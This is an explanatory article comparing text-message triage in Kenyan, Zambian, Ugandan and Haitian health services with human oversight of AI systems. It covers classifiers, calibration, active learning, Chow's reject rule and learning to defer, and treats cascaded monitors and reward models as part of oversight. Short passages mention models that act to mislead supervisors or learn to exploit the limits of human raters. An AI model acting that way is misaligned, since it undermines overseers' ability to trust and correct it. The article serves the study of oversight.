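# Sending uncertain cases to people: text-message triage in health services and the oversight of AI systems

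## Background: too many messages, too many model outputs

Message triage means sorting incoming messages by how urgently each one needs an answer. Health services that take questions by text message need it when they receive more messages than their staff can handle. Most messages can wait, such as questions about vitamins or a clinic's opening hours, but a few are urgent, and somebody has to read a message to find out which kind it is.

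The Kenyan non-profit Jacaranda Health runs PROMPTS, a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers. Zhang, Guo and colleagues, in *A Continual Pre-training Approach to Tele-Triaging Pregnant Women in Kenya* (2023), report traffic of about 1.1 million messages a month for a small team of helpdesk agents. *Enabling Digital Health by Automatic Classification of Short Messages* (Imran, Meier and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem at U-Report, which UNICEF uses to answer young Zambians' questions about HIV. U-Report had around 90,000 members and was gaining roughly a thousand more each day, and its staff could no longer get through the messages in time.

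Delay matters because a few of the messages are urgent. In *AI Meets Motherhood to Bridge the Information Gap in Africa*, Hamilton describes a woman who contacted PROMPTS when she was nine months pregnant and her baby had stopped moving. By then, software answered about 70% of the 10,000 to 12,000 questions that came in daily, and about a dozen nurses handled the rest, which is 250 to 300 questions per nurse per day.

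### One message, worked through

Suppose a pregnant woman texts, "Am 7 months, headache since yesterday and now seeing spots." In late pregnancy, a headache with disturbed vision can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, so a nurse would want to see the message at once.

A *classifier* is a program that assigns an input to one of a set of categories. The Zambian system had eight categories and the Kenyan one had 58, but two are enough for the headache, urgent and routine. The program computes a share for each category, and the shares add up to 1. If the shares are 0.58 for routine and 0.42 for urgent, the classifier's answer is "routine" and its *confidence*, its estimate of the probability that the answer is right, is 0.58. The headache is in fact urgent, so this error is *under-triage*, which means giving a case a lower urgency than it needs.

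What happens next depends on the *threshold*, the confidence level below which the case goes to someone else. This hand-over is called *deferral*, and the share of messages that the machine settles without it is the *coverage*. At a threshold of 0.75, the level PROMPTS used for automatic replies in a field trial, 0.58 is too low, so the message goes to a nurse. The nurse reads it and sees the danger, and the mistake delays the response by only a few minutes. If the classifier had put "routine" at 0.90, the woman would have received a stock reply about headaches and no nurse would have looked. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of research problems in the field, describes this failure in almost the same setting, where a classifier gives a wrong medical diagnosis so confidently that nobody inspects the case.

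The threshold helps only if the classifier makes more mistakes when its confidence is low. *Calibration* is how closely a classifier's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a well-calibrated classifier reports 0.58 on each of a hundred messages, about 58 of its answers should be correct. The same classifier still makes errors above the threshold, since it is wrong on about one in ten of the messages it scores at 0.90. Confidence also differs from urgency. A classifier may label a message about heavy bleeding "urgent" with 0.97 confidence, and a nurse must still read it before the others.

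The nurse's judgment about the headache is a *label*. If the service stores it with the message, the pair becomes a training example for the next version of the classifier. People also use labels to measure the classifier's accuracy. The label they treat as the correct answer is called the *reference label*, and in both message services it was the category the staff had chosen. A staff mistake can therefore affect both the classifier's training and the measurement of its accuracy.

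Classifiers are usually measured by precision and recall. Suppose 1,000 messages come in and 50 of them are urgent. The classifier flags 80 as urgent, and 40 of those are. *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that are urgent, here 40 of 80, or 50%. *Recall* is the share of urgent messages that the classifier flagged, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Accuracy can be high even when a classifier misses urgent messages. This one missed ten but was right on 950 of the 1,000 messages, or 95%. A program that called every message routine would also be 95% accurate, but it would catch no urgent messages.

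Researchers often combine precision and recall into one score, F1, which is their harmonic mean (about 0.62 in this example). With dozens of categories, they may report a weighted F1, in which each category counts in proportion to how common it is, so performance on a rare type of emergency has very little effect on the score.

*AUC*, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen urgent message a higher urgency score than a randomly chosen routine one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.50, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The thousand messages contain 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one urgent and one routine message, and a classifier with an AUC of 0.90 orders 42,750 of them correctly. Even with this respectable result, on average 95 routine messages rank above each urgent one. Whether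 a nurse reaches the urgent message depends on how far down the list she has time to read.

### Judging what a model produces

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, also need someone to judge what their models produce, but the models produce more than people can check. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), lists training, evaluation and monitoring as the uses for these judgments.

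*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to train a model using human judgments, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Having people write exemplary answers is fairly expensive, so people instead rate answers that the model has written, often by choosing the better of two. Developers use these preference labels to train a second model, the *reward model*, which can score any answer, including the great majority that no person ever sees. They then adjust the first model towards answers with high scores. A limited number of human labels is thus the basis for a very large number of automatic scores, much as a nurse's labels are the basis for sorting messages she never opens.

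Evaluating a model means measuring how often its outputs are false or harmful, so somebody has to mark a sample of them. Monitoring, which means watching what a model does while it is in use, is the task most like running a helpdesk. Shah and colleagues recommend that a system that is cheap to run check every output and pass "the most suspicious or unclear cases" to more capable and more expensive monitors.

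An AI model can also do the judging at any of these points. Such a model, called an *AI rater* or LLM judge, scores or labels the outputs of another model. It can rate everything and send its uncertain cases to people, an arrangement Jain and colleagues tested on fact-checking.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to statements collected in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). In the leading open-source AI projects examined in the paper, code output rose while the number of human review comments per line fell. Comments are an indirect measure of review, since a reviewer can read carefully and write nothing. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if its staff can't review code as fast as its model Claude generates it.

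### Volume and difficulty

*Scalable oversight* is the usual name for methods of supervising AI systems whose outputs are too many or too hard for people to judge unaided. Researchers have used the term for each of these two problems.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a shortage of human time, using the example of a robot that cleans an office. The real standard for the robot's work is how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. The paper assumes the user can make this judgment but can't spend hours on every training example, so the robot learns from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. These signals are imperfect, because a robot that sweeps the mess under the rug also leaves no visible dirt. The paper proposes making better use of the limited "oversight budget". The robot might get the user's full evaluation on a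 random tenth of its attempts, or it might request evaluations of the attempts that would teach it most. The second option is a form of *active learning*, in which people label the examples that are most useful to the learner.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) cite the 2016 paper but address a harder problem, "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". They want supervision to stay reliable when the model knows things its supervisors don't, or when it is acting to mislead them, and giving supervisors more hours might not help in those cases.

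Later surveys also discuss both the cost of human evaluation and its difficulty. *AI Alignment* (2023) traces the need for scalable oversight to the cost of frequent human evaluation and, separately, to the complexity of what AI systems do, giving book summaries and complex code as examples. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classifies problems as tractable or fundamental, depending on whether people can expect to fix them. It treats mistakes that raters make from lack of time, attention or care as tractable, but the inability to evaluate a hard task as fundamental, because people can give poor feedback on it even with perfect information and plenty of time.

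Google DeepMind's researchers prefer the term "amplified oversight" because of this ambiguity. Jain and colleagues use it, and explain in a footnote that "scalable oversight" may also refer to spreading oversight across a large number of inputs. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) had made the same distinction in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, where amplified oversight means supervising any single situation well and does not necessarily include scaling to large numbers of situations, as in monitoring. The feedback should be as good as a person would give if they understood all of the AI system's reasons for its output and had unlimited ability to reflect. The team's later update, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), describes amplified oversight as enabling weak overseers to give good incentives to strong AI systems, and covers monitoring under a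 separate heading.

Some cases are hard to classify as a problem of volume or of difficulty. Shah, Irpan and colleagues imagine an AI system that writes legal contracts of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers could check such a contract, but it would take them so long that a single case would use up the budget. A person rating a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is worse off, because the move may rest on reasons the person would not find however long they looked. One rough test is to imagine giving the reviewer ten times the hours, or nine equally skilled colleagues. The problem is volume if the verdicts would then be right, and difficulty if they would still be wrong.

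It is disputed whether the volume of AI output or its difficulty will strain human oversight first. Bodkin and colleagues argue that volume threatens to overwhelm oversight long before experts become unable to understand the output. That seems plausible for code review but too simple as a general claim, because Shah, Irpan and colleagues noted in 2025 that AI systems could already produce answers to hard science questions that even experts found difficult to follow. Volume can also make code harder to understand, because people who stop reading it lose their grasp of it. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee on days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". They also cite randomised experiments in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help were worse at understanding and debugging code afterwards.

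### An analogy to test

Health services built message triage to handle volume. A nurse who reads about the headache and the spots knows what to do, but she doesn't have time to read every message. Sending uncertain cases to a person helps because that person usually judges them better than the machine did. Text messages are short, and some are too vague or cover two subjects at once. If a nurse can't tell what is wrong from the text, she can send the woman to a clinic, where an examination may settle the matter. A person who rates a model's answer to a hard scientific question may have no better authority to send it to.

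The comparison between message triage and AI oversight is an analogy, and each part of it needs to be tested separately. Zhang and colleagues and Imran and colleagues set out to relieve overloaded health staff. They did not propose the analogy, and neither paper makes any claim about AI safety. Jain and colleagues made the connection from the AI side, listing work on algorithmic triage as related to their own method.

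The women who write to PROMPTS gain nothing by evading its classifier. Training, however, can reward a language model for faults that the raters and the reward model miss, because the developer adjusts it towards whatever they score highly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that an AI system trained this way can learn to exploit the limits of the people overseeing it.

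## How a message classifier learns from selected human labels

A classifier needs messages that people have already labelled, but the staff who could label them can't keep up with incoming messages. Imran and colleagues built AIDR-SMS, a program designed to work with few labels, and tested it with UNICEF's U-Report service in Zambia. They based it on AIDR (Artificial Intelligence for Disaster Response), a platform their research group had designed mainly for sorting tweets.

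### From text message to training example

UNICEF's staff sorted U-Report questions into eight categories: symptoms, definitions of terms, male circumcision, HIV testing, treatment, pregnancy, transmission and prevention. One question in the paper reads "Can an STI result in 2 HIV if not treatd on time?" UNICEF filed it under treatment, but transmission could also fit, since the writer asks whether one infection can lead to another.

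AIDR-SMS first breaks a message like this into features, which are its single words and pairs of neighbouring words. The end of the question contains features such as "on", "time" and "on time". Even a few hundred messages produce thousands of features, most of them useless for telling the categories apart, so the program keeps only the 800 with the highest *information gain*. Information gain measures how much knowing whether a message contains a feature reduces uncertainty about the message's category. "Circumcision" has a high information gain because nearly every message that contains it belongs to the same category, while "please" has almost none. The misspelt "treatd" is useless unless it also appears in a labelled message.

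The classifier is a *random forest*. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the message contains "pills", that ends in a category. A random forest combines many such trees, each grown from a different random sample of the labelled messages, and assigns the message the category that the most trees reach. The confidence is usually the proportion of trees that reach that category. If 55 out of 100 trees reach the treatment category, the confidence is 0.55.

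The program picks incoming messages for people to label, skipping any that repeat a message it has already picked. It shows each one to the labellers beside a list of the categories and their descriptions. A label becomes final when two of three labellers agree on it, so one person's mistake can't decide it. An administrator can also review the labelled messages and delete any that seem wrong. After every 50 new labels, the program trains a new classifier on 80% of the labelled messages and tests it on the other 20%.

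The program can't use confidence to choose the first messages, because no classifier exists yet. Once it has a classifier, it gives labelling priority to messages on which the classifier's confidence is 0.60 or less. The STI question, at an imagined 0.55, would move towards the front of the queue, while a message at 0.95 would wait because a person's label would probably just confirm the classifier's answer. Labelling continues until an expert finds the accuracy acceptable, and it can start again if accuracy drops. Imran and colleagues expected accuracy to drop when, for example, people began writing about a symptom that none of the labelled messages mentioned.

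### What the pilot measured

UNICEF Zambia supplied 60,000 previously collected messages, which the researchers ran through the system as though they were arriving live. Nobody was waiting for a reply, so the pilot could not show whether people got help sooner. After 740 labels, about 1.2% of the collection, the AUC reached 82%. UNICEF considered this acceptable, and the system classified the rest.

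AUC measures how well a classifier ranks messages, so an AUC of 82% does not mean that it put 82% of them in the right category. Suppose three questions about treatment each receive 0.35 for treatment and 0.40 for prevention. The classifier files all three under prevention, so its accuracy on them is zero. But if no other message scores above 0.10 for treatment, the three still come first in the treatment ranking, and the AUC for treatment is 1, the maximum. Ranking mattered to UNICEF because its staff received the messages in each category in order of confidence. However, the paper gives one AUC for eight categories and does not explain how the researchers combined the results.

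The figure also comes from a small test, which used a fifth of the labelled messages, fewer than 200 in total or roughly 20 per category. These messages may not have resembled ordinary traffic, because the system had favoured uncertain messages for labelling. The researchers did not train a second classifier on 740 randomly chosen messages for comparison. The pilot therefore shows that a useful ranking was possible with 740 labels, but not whether choosing uncertain messages helped.

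Imran and colleagues present the system as a form of crowdsourcing, in which many people each do a small part of the work. In the pilot, UNICEF experts did all the labelling, and the researchers mention training two of them. If the pilot kept to the two-of-three rule, 740 final labels took at least 1,480 readings by experts. Volunteers might have been cheaper, but the pilot provides no evidence of how well they would have labelled the messages.

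Makai's 2024 University of Zambia dissertation, *Categorisation of Sexual Reproductive Health Short Messages Texts into Thematic Areas*, is a later study of the same service that reports classifier accuracy. It describes counsellors who answered each message and then added it to a tally of topics with pen and notepad. A tally sheet shows they were still doing this in April 2019, three years after the AIDR-SMS paper appeared. Sorting took them about two minutes per message. With help from the service's experts, Makai labelled 50,877 randomly chosen messages in 14 categories and compared several kinds of classifier. The best, a support vector machine, put 70.4% of the test messages in the right category, compared with 66.5% for a random forest. Always guessing the most common category would have been right 21% of the time.

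These results can't be compared with the pilot's 82%, because the measure, the categories and the test messages all differ. In an earlier trial with only 1,770 labelled messages, Makai's support vector machines had reached about 58%. Using nearly 29 times as many labels raised that figure by roughly 12 percentage points. Additional labels improve accuracy by much less as their number grows, which is the reason for trying to choose carefully which messages people label.

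### Spellings and keywords

Better features can also reduce the number of labels a classifier needs. *Subword Variation in Text Message Classification* (Munro and Manning, 2010) studies 600 text messages in Chichewa, collected over four months from a clinic in rural Malawi where community health workers sent reports and requests by text. The nine possible labels included tuberculosis, a patient's death and a request for a doctor. The messages contained more than 40 forms of the word for "patient". The dictionary form, *odwala*, made up only 32% of the occurrences, and over half of the other forms appeared just once. A classifier that uses whole words, as AIDR-SMS does, has to learn each form separately and can learn nothing about forms missing from its training data.

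Munro and Manning's program standardised common spelling variations, such as *r* for *l*, and then split words into meaningful parts. *Ndimafuna*, "I want", becomes *ndi*, *ma*, *fun* and *a*. The program can then recognise "I" and "want" inside a longer word it has not seen before. Splitting the words raised *micro-F*, a single F1 score computed from the pooled decisions on all the labels, from 0.593 to 0.684. On English translations of the same messages the gain was only 0.009, which suggests that tests on English text can miss most of the difficulty caused by unfamiliar word forms.

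The researchers also compared the program with keyword filters, which the clinic's software already offered. The comparison favored the filters, because the researchers used the correct labels to pick the best keywords and the best order for applying them. Even so, the filters reached a micro-F of only 0.403. They found 84% of the labels that belonged to the messages, but about three in four of the labels they assigned were wrong. The trained classifier found 60%, and about 80% of the labels it assigned were correct. When the researchers raised the confidence required to assign a label, precision rose to 90% and recall fell to 35.3%. For every 100 labels that belonged, the classifier then assigned about 39 labels, 35 of them correct, and left 65 for staff to add.

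Micro-F gives most weight to common labels, so it somewhat overstates the system's performance across labels. F1 was 0.85 for "patient-related", which applied to 394 of the 600 messages, but the lowest score among the nine labels was 0.16, and their unweighted average was 0.46.

Keywords worked better as a supplement to a classifier in Uganda, where UNICEF launched U-Report in 2011. By October 2013, more than 240,000 young people had joined and were sending 170,000 texts a month, according to an IBM press release (2013). Most of these texts answered polls, but about 20,000 were unsolicited, and an initial analysis suggested that 7% of those needed immediate action from community leaders or the government. UNICEF volunteers labelled 54,000 messages to train IBM's classifier, which sorted texts into 12 topics with about 85% accuracy.

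Melville and colleagues described the system in *Amplifying the Voice of Youth in Africa via Text Analytics* (2013), and *Hear People's Voice* summarises their method. They began with keyword lists written by experts, which worked quite well for health and nutrition but poorly for a broad topic like social policy. A classifier trained on labelled messages did better on average, partly because it picked up words the experts had not thought of. Of the 20 words that best identified messages about violence against children, only seven were on the experts' list.

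The researchers then combined the two sources in a *naive Bayes* classifier. This kind of classifier estimates how probable each word is within each topic, multiplies the probabilities of all the words in a message, allows for how common the topic is, and picks the topic with the highest result. For the probability of a word *w* in a topic *c*, the combined model uses

P(w | c) = a₁ × P₁(w | c) + a₂ × P₂(w | c),

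where P₁ and P₂ are the estimates from the labelled messages and from the experts' list, and a₁ and a₂ are weights that add up to 1. Suppose "borehole" makes up 0.2% of the words in labelled messages about water, while the estimate based on the experts' list is 2%. With equal weights, the combined figure is 1.1%. A keyword that happens to be missing from the labelled messages still counts in this way. Melville and colleagues also tried weights based on how well each model performed, but equal weights worked better, and they suspected that the fitted weights had followed accidents of the data.

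UNICEF's staff would choose a topic and read down the list from the top, but too many of the top messages were still irrelevant. To fix this, the system placed all messages containing a keyword above all others, keeping the classifier's order within each group. This made the top of the list more accurate, but it also pushed down relevant messages whose writers had used unexpected words.

iRevolution's *Making All Voices Count Using SMS and Advanced Computing* reports that the system was 40% more accurate than keywords alone and that its quality ranged from 69.8% for family and relationships to 98.4% for water. It does not name the measure behind that range, so the percentages may not be comparable with IBM's 85%. Sorting by topic also doesn't pick out the 7% of messages that need action. "Emergency" was one of the topics, but IBM still listed the automatic marking of messages by the action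 they need as future work.

### Which message to label next

The Ugandan project had volunteers to label 54,000 messages. When people can label only several hundred, the choice of messages matters more, and the usual approach is to pick the ones the classifier is most uncertain about. There are several ways to calculate this uncertainty from the probabilities the classifier assigns to the categories.

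*Least confidence* looks only at the largest share and picks the message for which it is smallest. AIDR-SMS's cut-off at 0.60 is a rule of this type. *Margin* selection subtracts the second-largest share from the largest and picks the message with the smallest difference. *Entropy* uses all the shares. For shares p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

Entropy is 0 when one category has the whole share. With eight categories, it reaches its maximum of 3 when each has an eighth. The rule picks the message with the highest entropy. AIDR-SMS chooses its features by information gain, which is a reduction in entropy.

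The three rules can disagree. Take three invented messages and the eight Zambian categories:

- **Partner:** "My partner tested positive last week, we used a condom, what now". The classifier gives testing 0.40, prevention 0.30 and transmission 0.30.
- **Pills:** "If I take the pills can my wife still get it". It gives treatment 0.48, transmission 0.47 and prevention 0.05.
- **Worried:** "Pls help am worried". It gives symptoms 0.51 and each of the other seven categories 0.07.

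| Message | Largest share | Margin | Entropy | Rank by least confidence | Rank by margin | Rank by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.57 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Pills | 0.48 | 0.01 | 1.24 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Worried | 0.51 | 0.44 | 2.38 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Each rule puts a different message first. Margin selection picks the pills message, and labelling it would help the classifier separate treatment from transmission. Entropy picks "Pls help am worried", but labelling it may not help, because the labeller can't tell what the message is about either. A classifier can be uncertain because it has seen too few examples, which more labels will fix, or because the message is vague, and the shares alone don't show which. In AIDR-SMS all three messages would get priority, since none has a share above 0.60.

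With only two categories, the three measures always rank messages in the same order. If the larger share is p, the smaller is 1 − p, so each measure depends only on p.

In *Integrating Crowdsourcing and Active Learning for Classification of Work-Life Events from Tweets*, Zhao, Prosperi and colleagues (2020) set out to build a classifier that could tell whether a tweet reported the loss of a job. Workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled tweets in batches of twelve for ten cents a batch. Two tweets in each batch were controls. The researchers threw out a batch if the worker got either control wrong or finished in under 47 seconds, about the time it took to click through without reading.

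The crowd labelled 7,220 tweets. Zhao and colleagues trained their starting classifiers on 2,000 of them, set 1,000 aside for testing, and hid the labels of the rest, revealing them 300 at a time as a selection rule picked tweets. Besides random selection, they tried least confidence, entropy and two committee methods. A committee is a group of different classifiers trained on the same labels, and the most useful tweet to label is the one they disagree on most. *Vote entropy* measures this disagreement by applying the entropy formula to the members' votes, while *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how far each member's predicted probabilities are from the committee's average.

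The abstract reports that active learning reduced the number of tweets needed and that the four strategies did not differ substantially, but the detailed results are less favourable. Entropy got two simpler classifiers, logistic regression and a random forest, to their best performance with the fewest tweets, while least confidence had no clear advantage over random selection. The committee methods were slightly better than random selection for a group of simpler classifiers, but none of the strategies helped neural networks.

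The gap between entropy and least confidence is odd because a tweet either reports a job loss or doesn't, and with only two categories the two rules should have selected the same tweets from the same classifier. Chance differences between runs or some detail of the programming would explain the gap better than any merit of entropy, so "no substantial difference" is the safer reading. The experiment also started with 2,000 labels, when the classifiers were already performing about as well as they would in ordinary use, with F-scores of 0.74 to 0.79 for the three tested singly. AIDR-SMS, by comparison, stopped at 740 labels. Careful selection probably matters most in the first few hundred labels, which the experiment didn't cover.

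Selection also changes the mix of examples that a classifier learns from, which can do harm. After the Haitian earthquake of January 2010, people sent tens of thousands of texts to an emergency number. Munro (2011), in *Subword and spatiotemporal models for identifying actionable information in Haitian Kreyol*, used 40,811 of them to train a classifier to identify messages responders could act on. Munro split the texts chronologically into 100 groups and tested the classifier on each group after training it on all the earlier ones. The classifier achieved an F1 of 0.855 with words, locations, times and senders as features.

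When Munro removed messages without an identifiable location beforehand, because responders could not act on them, F1 fell to 0.428. Removing easy negatives from a test can't by itself lower the score, so the drop must have come from the training. Without the discarded messages, many of them general questions or requests for work, the classifier had fewer examples from which to learn what a routine message looks like. Munro filtered by location rather than confidence, but a training set made up only of doubtful messages could also lack routine examples.

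Rob Munro tried a different selection rule on the Haitian messages in his doctoral thesis, *Processing short-message communications in low-resource languages* (2012). People labelled the messages that looked most likely to need action, whether or not the classifier was uncertain about them. With only 5% of the incoming messages labelled, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.756. The rule suits a search for something rare. Responders in Haiti treated only about 5% of the messages as candidates for action, so labelling 100 messages at random would have turned up about five candidates.

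Both rules rely on the classifier's own scores. If it classifies the text about a headache and spots as routine with 0.90 confidence, the message looks neither uncertain nor urgent, and neither rule would select it for labelling. A service can find such errors by also having people label some messages picked at random.

### Messages about two things

UNICEF's staff were generally satisfied with AIDR-SMS, but they found that its high accuracy was limited to messages with one main topic. The random forest had to put each message in a single category, but people often write about several topics at once. The staff worked around this by giving it only simple messages. They could do that with a stored collection, but a service can't ask a worried teenager to limit each message to one topic.

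Uncertainty selection also tends to pick messages that cover two topics. The question about the pills and the wife concerns both treatment and transmission, so shares of 0.48 and 0.47 describe it fairly well. The classifier's confidence is low because the message fits both categories, not because it has seen too few examples. AIDR-SMS would still send the message to the labellers, who would have to choose one category and might well disagree. If two of them chose treatment, the next classifier would learn that the words about the wife also point to treatment. More labels of this kind could raise the classifier's confidence without making it more useful.

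UNICEF therefore asked for a version that could give a message several labels, which Imran and colleagues listed as future work. The Malawi system already allowed zero to nine labels per message. Classifiers of this kind usually make a separate yes-or-no decision for each label, so the shares no longer have to add up to 1. The pills message could then score 0.90 for treatment and 0.85 for transmission, and would no longer look uncertain. UNICEF also asked to be able to train new classifiers on labels from earlier projects, so that its experts wouldn't have to start labeling from scratch each time.

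### Labelling for training and deferral for a decision

AIDR-SMS sorted messages into categories so that UNICEF's staff could download each category and pass it to the right experts for a reply. A message with a confidence of 0.55 went into a category like any other, but because it fell below the 0.60 threshold, the program also put it forward for labelling and added the label to the training set. The 0.60 rule therefore selected messages for training and was not a safety check that decided whether the program or a person should answer.

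PROMPTS, the Kenyan service, used its threshold of 0.75 for deferral, which is meant to get a particular woman the right answer. A training label is meant to improve the sorting of later messages. Labelling can wait until tomorrow, but a deferred message may need a reply sooner. If forty women ask the same confusing question in one morning, labelling one or two of the messages is enough for the classifier to learn from, and AIDR-SMS would drop the repeats, but all forty women still need a reply. A message like "Pls help am worried" is a poor training example, though it gives a nurse good reason to write back. A service can stop labelling once its classifier is good enough, but it has to keep deferring for as long as uncertain messages come in.

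AI developers also use people's judgments both to label training data and to decide cases that a system defers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a cleaning robot that collects training labels by requesting evaluations of its most informative attempts. An example of deferral is a monitor that takes little compute to run and passes suspicious outputs to a stronger monitor.

A nurse who handles a deferred message also produces a label that can help train the classifier. If a service trained only on these labels, it would leave out every message the classifier was confident about, including those the classifier got wrong. Munro's result in Haiti is a reason to avoid such a one-sided training set.

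## The rule that decides which cases a person sees

Once a classifier has scored a message, the service can either act on the classifier's answer or have a nurse read the message. Reading takes the nurse's time, and acting on the answer risks a mistake. A sensible rule compares the *expected cost* of each choice, which is the sum of the costs of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

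### Comparing the costs

Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that the message belongs to each category, and let L(a, j) be the cost of giving answer *a* when the right category is *j*. Correct answers cost nothing. The expected cost of accepting the classifier's answer is

A = p₁ × L(a, 1) + p₂ × L(a, 2) + …

Deferring costs *r*, the price of one review, plus *H*, the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. The service should defer when

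A > r + H.

Suppose a classifier correctly estimates that a message has a 90% chance of being routine and a 10% chance of being an emergency. A missed emergency counts as a loss of 100 and a review as a loss of 1. A confidence threshold of 0.75, like the one in Kenya, accepts the "routine" label. Accepting it has an expected loss of 0.10 × 100 = 10, compared with 1 for a review by a nurse who never makes mistakes. If the nurse misses one in twenty of the emergencies she reads, *H* is 0.10 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5 and the expected loss from deferral is 1.5, still far less than 10.

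The two choices are equally good when the chance of an emergency is 1% if the nurse is perfect, and only 2% if she misses half of all emergencies. Even a rather unreliable reviewer is therefore worth using if she catches some of the emergencies that the classifier misses. If she missed all of them, *H* would equal *A*, and the review would be wasted however dangerous the message was.

The service may also be able to act on "urgent" automatically, by telling the woman to go to a clinic. Suppose a missed emergency counts as a loss of 100, a needless trip as 2 and a nurse's review as 1. If *p* is the chance of an emergency, the expected loss is 100p for an automatic "routine" and 2(1 − p) for an automatic "urgent". At 10%, "urgent" is the better automatic answer (1.8 against 10), although "routine" is far more likely to be right. Review by a nurse who is always right has a lower expected loss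 than either automatic answer when the chance of an emergency is between 1% and 50%, whereas a 0.75 confidence threshold sends her the messages between 25% and 75%.

| Chance of emergency | Classifier's confidence | 0.75 threshold | Cost rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.995 | automatic "routine" | automatic "routine" |
| 10% | 0.90 | automatic "routine" | nurse |
| 40% | 0.60 | nurse | nurse |
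| 60% | 0.60 | nurse | automatic "urgent" |
| 90% | 0.90 | automatic "urgent" | automatic "urgent" |

Confidence is misleading because it measures how likely a mistake is but not how much harm it would do. The messages at 40% and 60% have the same confidence, but a mistake on the first would mean missing an emergency, while a mistake on the second would only mean a needless trip.

### Chow's rule

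C. K. Chow studied machines that recognise printed characters and can decline to answer when a character is unclear. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for deciding when to decline. In its simplest form, every mistake costs 1, every rejection costs a fixed amount *c*, and nothing further can go wrong after a rejection. If the classifier's confidence is *m*, accepting its answer has an expected cost of 1 − m, so the machine should reject when

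1 − m > c, or equivalently m < 1 − c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example of the cost rule with equal error costs and a perfect reviewer. The rejection cost is 0.2, so the classifier should answer only if its confidence is above 0.8. Confidences of 0.88 and 0.96 therefore lead to the same decision.

If correct answers also have a cost, the machine should reject when 1 − m exceeds (w_r − w_c) / (w_e − w_c), where w_r is the cost of rejecting, w_c the cost of a correct answer and w_e the cost of an error. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that this ratio treats all types of error alike, and that the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which never happens in practice.

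Under Chow's formula, a service that defers to a person when confidence is below 0.75 treats reading a message as a quarter as bad as any mistake, whether the mistake is missing a haemorrhage or putting a vitamin question in the wrong category. People may find it hard to agree that a missed emergency is a hundred times as bad as a review, but any threshold they choose still implies a ratio.

### Coverage against errors

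Many developers leave costs out and choose how many cases the machine should decide, an approach called *selective prediction*. Suppose a classifier sorts 1,000 messages, with a confidence of 0.95 on 600 of them, 0.80 on 300 and 0.60 on 100. If its confidence matches how often it is right, it makes 30, 60 and 40 mistakes in the three groups. If the service accepts every classification, coverage (the share of messages the classifier decides) is 100% and the error rate is 13%. A threshold of 0.75 lowers coverage to 90% and the error rate among accepted messages to 10%. At 0.90, coverage is 60% and the error rate is 5%.

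A plot of these pairs is called an *error-reject curve*. Chow showed that an optimal system's error rate can be calculated directly from the share of cases rejected at each threshold, as in the example. Some newer methods, including the one in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), choose the threshold to provide a statistical guarantee on the error rate.

The curve describes only the cases that the machine keeps. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) note in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that selective prediction assumes no expert takes over the rest. A service could have a low error rate on its automatic answers while its nurses did worse than the classifier would have on the cases sent to them. Jain and colleagues checked for this in their fact-checking study. Their human raters were less accurate than the AI rater overall but more accurate on the cases where its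 confidence was low, so deferring those cases helped.

### Learning where the person is better

*Learning to defer* takes the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses into account when deciding which cases to pass on. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a program that detects melanoma but often misses the kind that has no pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising that kind, the program should answer despite its uncertainty. It should pass on cases of another disease that the doctor knows very well, even when it is fairly sure of its own answer. Madras and colleagues proved that the older approach of rejecting at a fixed cost is the special case in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same on every case. *H* in the cost rule is then a constant that can be added to *r*.

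Mozannar and Sontag developed a practical way to train such a system. Each training example contains the input, the correct answer and the expert's answer. They add "defer" to the list of categories. Training raises the score of the correct category on each example, and also raises the score of "defer" if the expert was right. In use, the system picks the option with the highest score. They proved that the ideal solution to this training problem follows the right rule, deferring when the expert is at least as likely to be correct as the classifier's best answer.

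Training the classifier and the deferral rule together also helps when the classifier is too simple to learn every kind of case, because it can then concentrate on the kinds that the expert gets wrong.

One of Mozannar and Sontag's experiments used small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They simulated the reviewer by drawing from answers given by real online workers, and this simulated reviewer was right 95.2% of the time. The alternative method in the table estimated the classifier's and the reviewer's confidence separately and gave each image to whichever had the higher estimate.

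| Method | Images the classifier decided | Its accuracy on those | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate confidence estimates | 79% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| Learning to defer | 52% | 99.2% | 96.3% |

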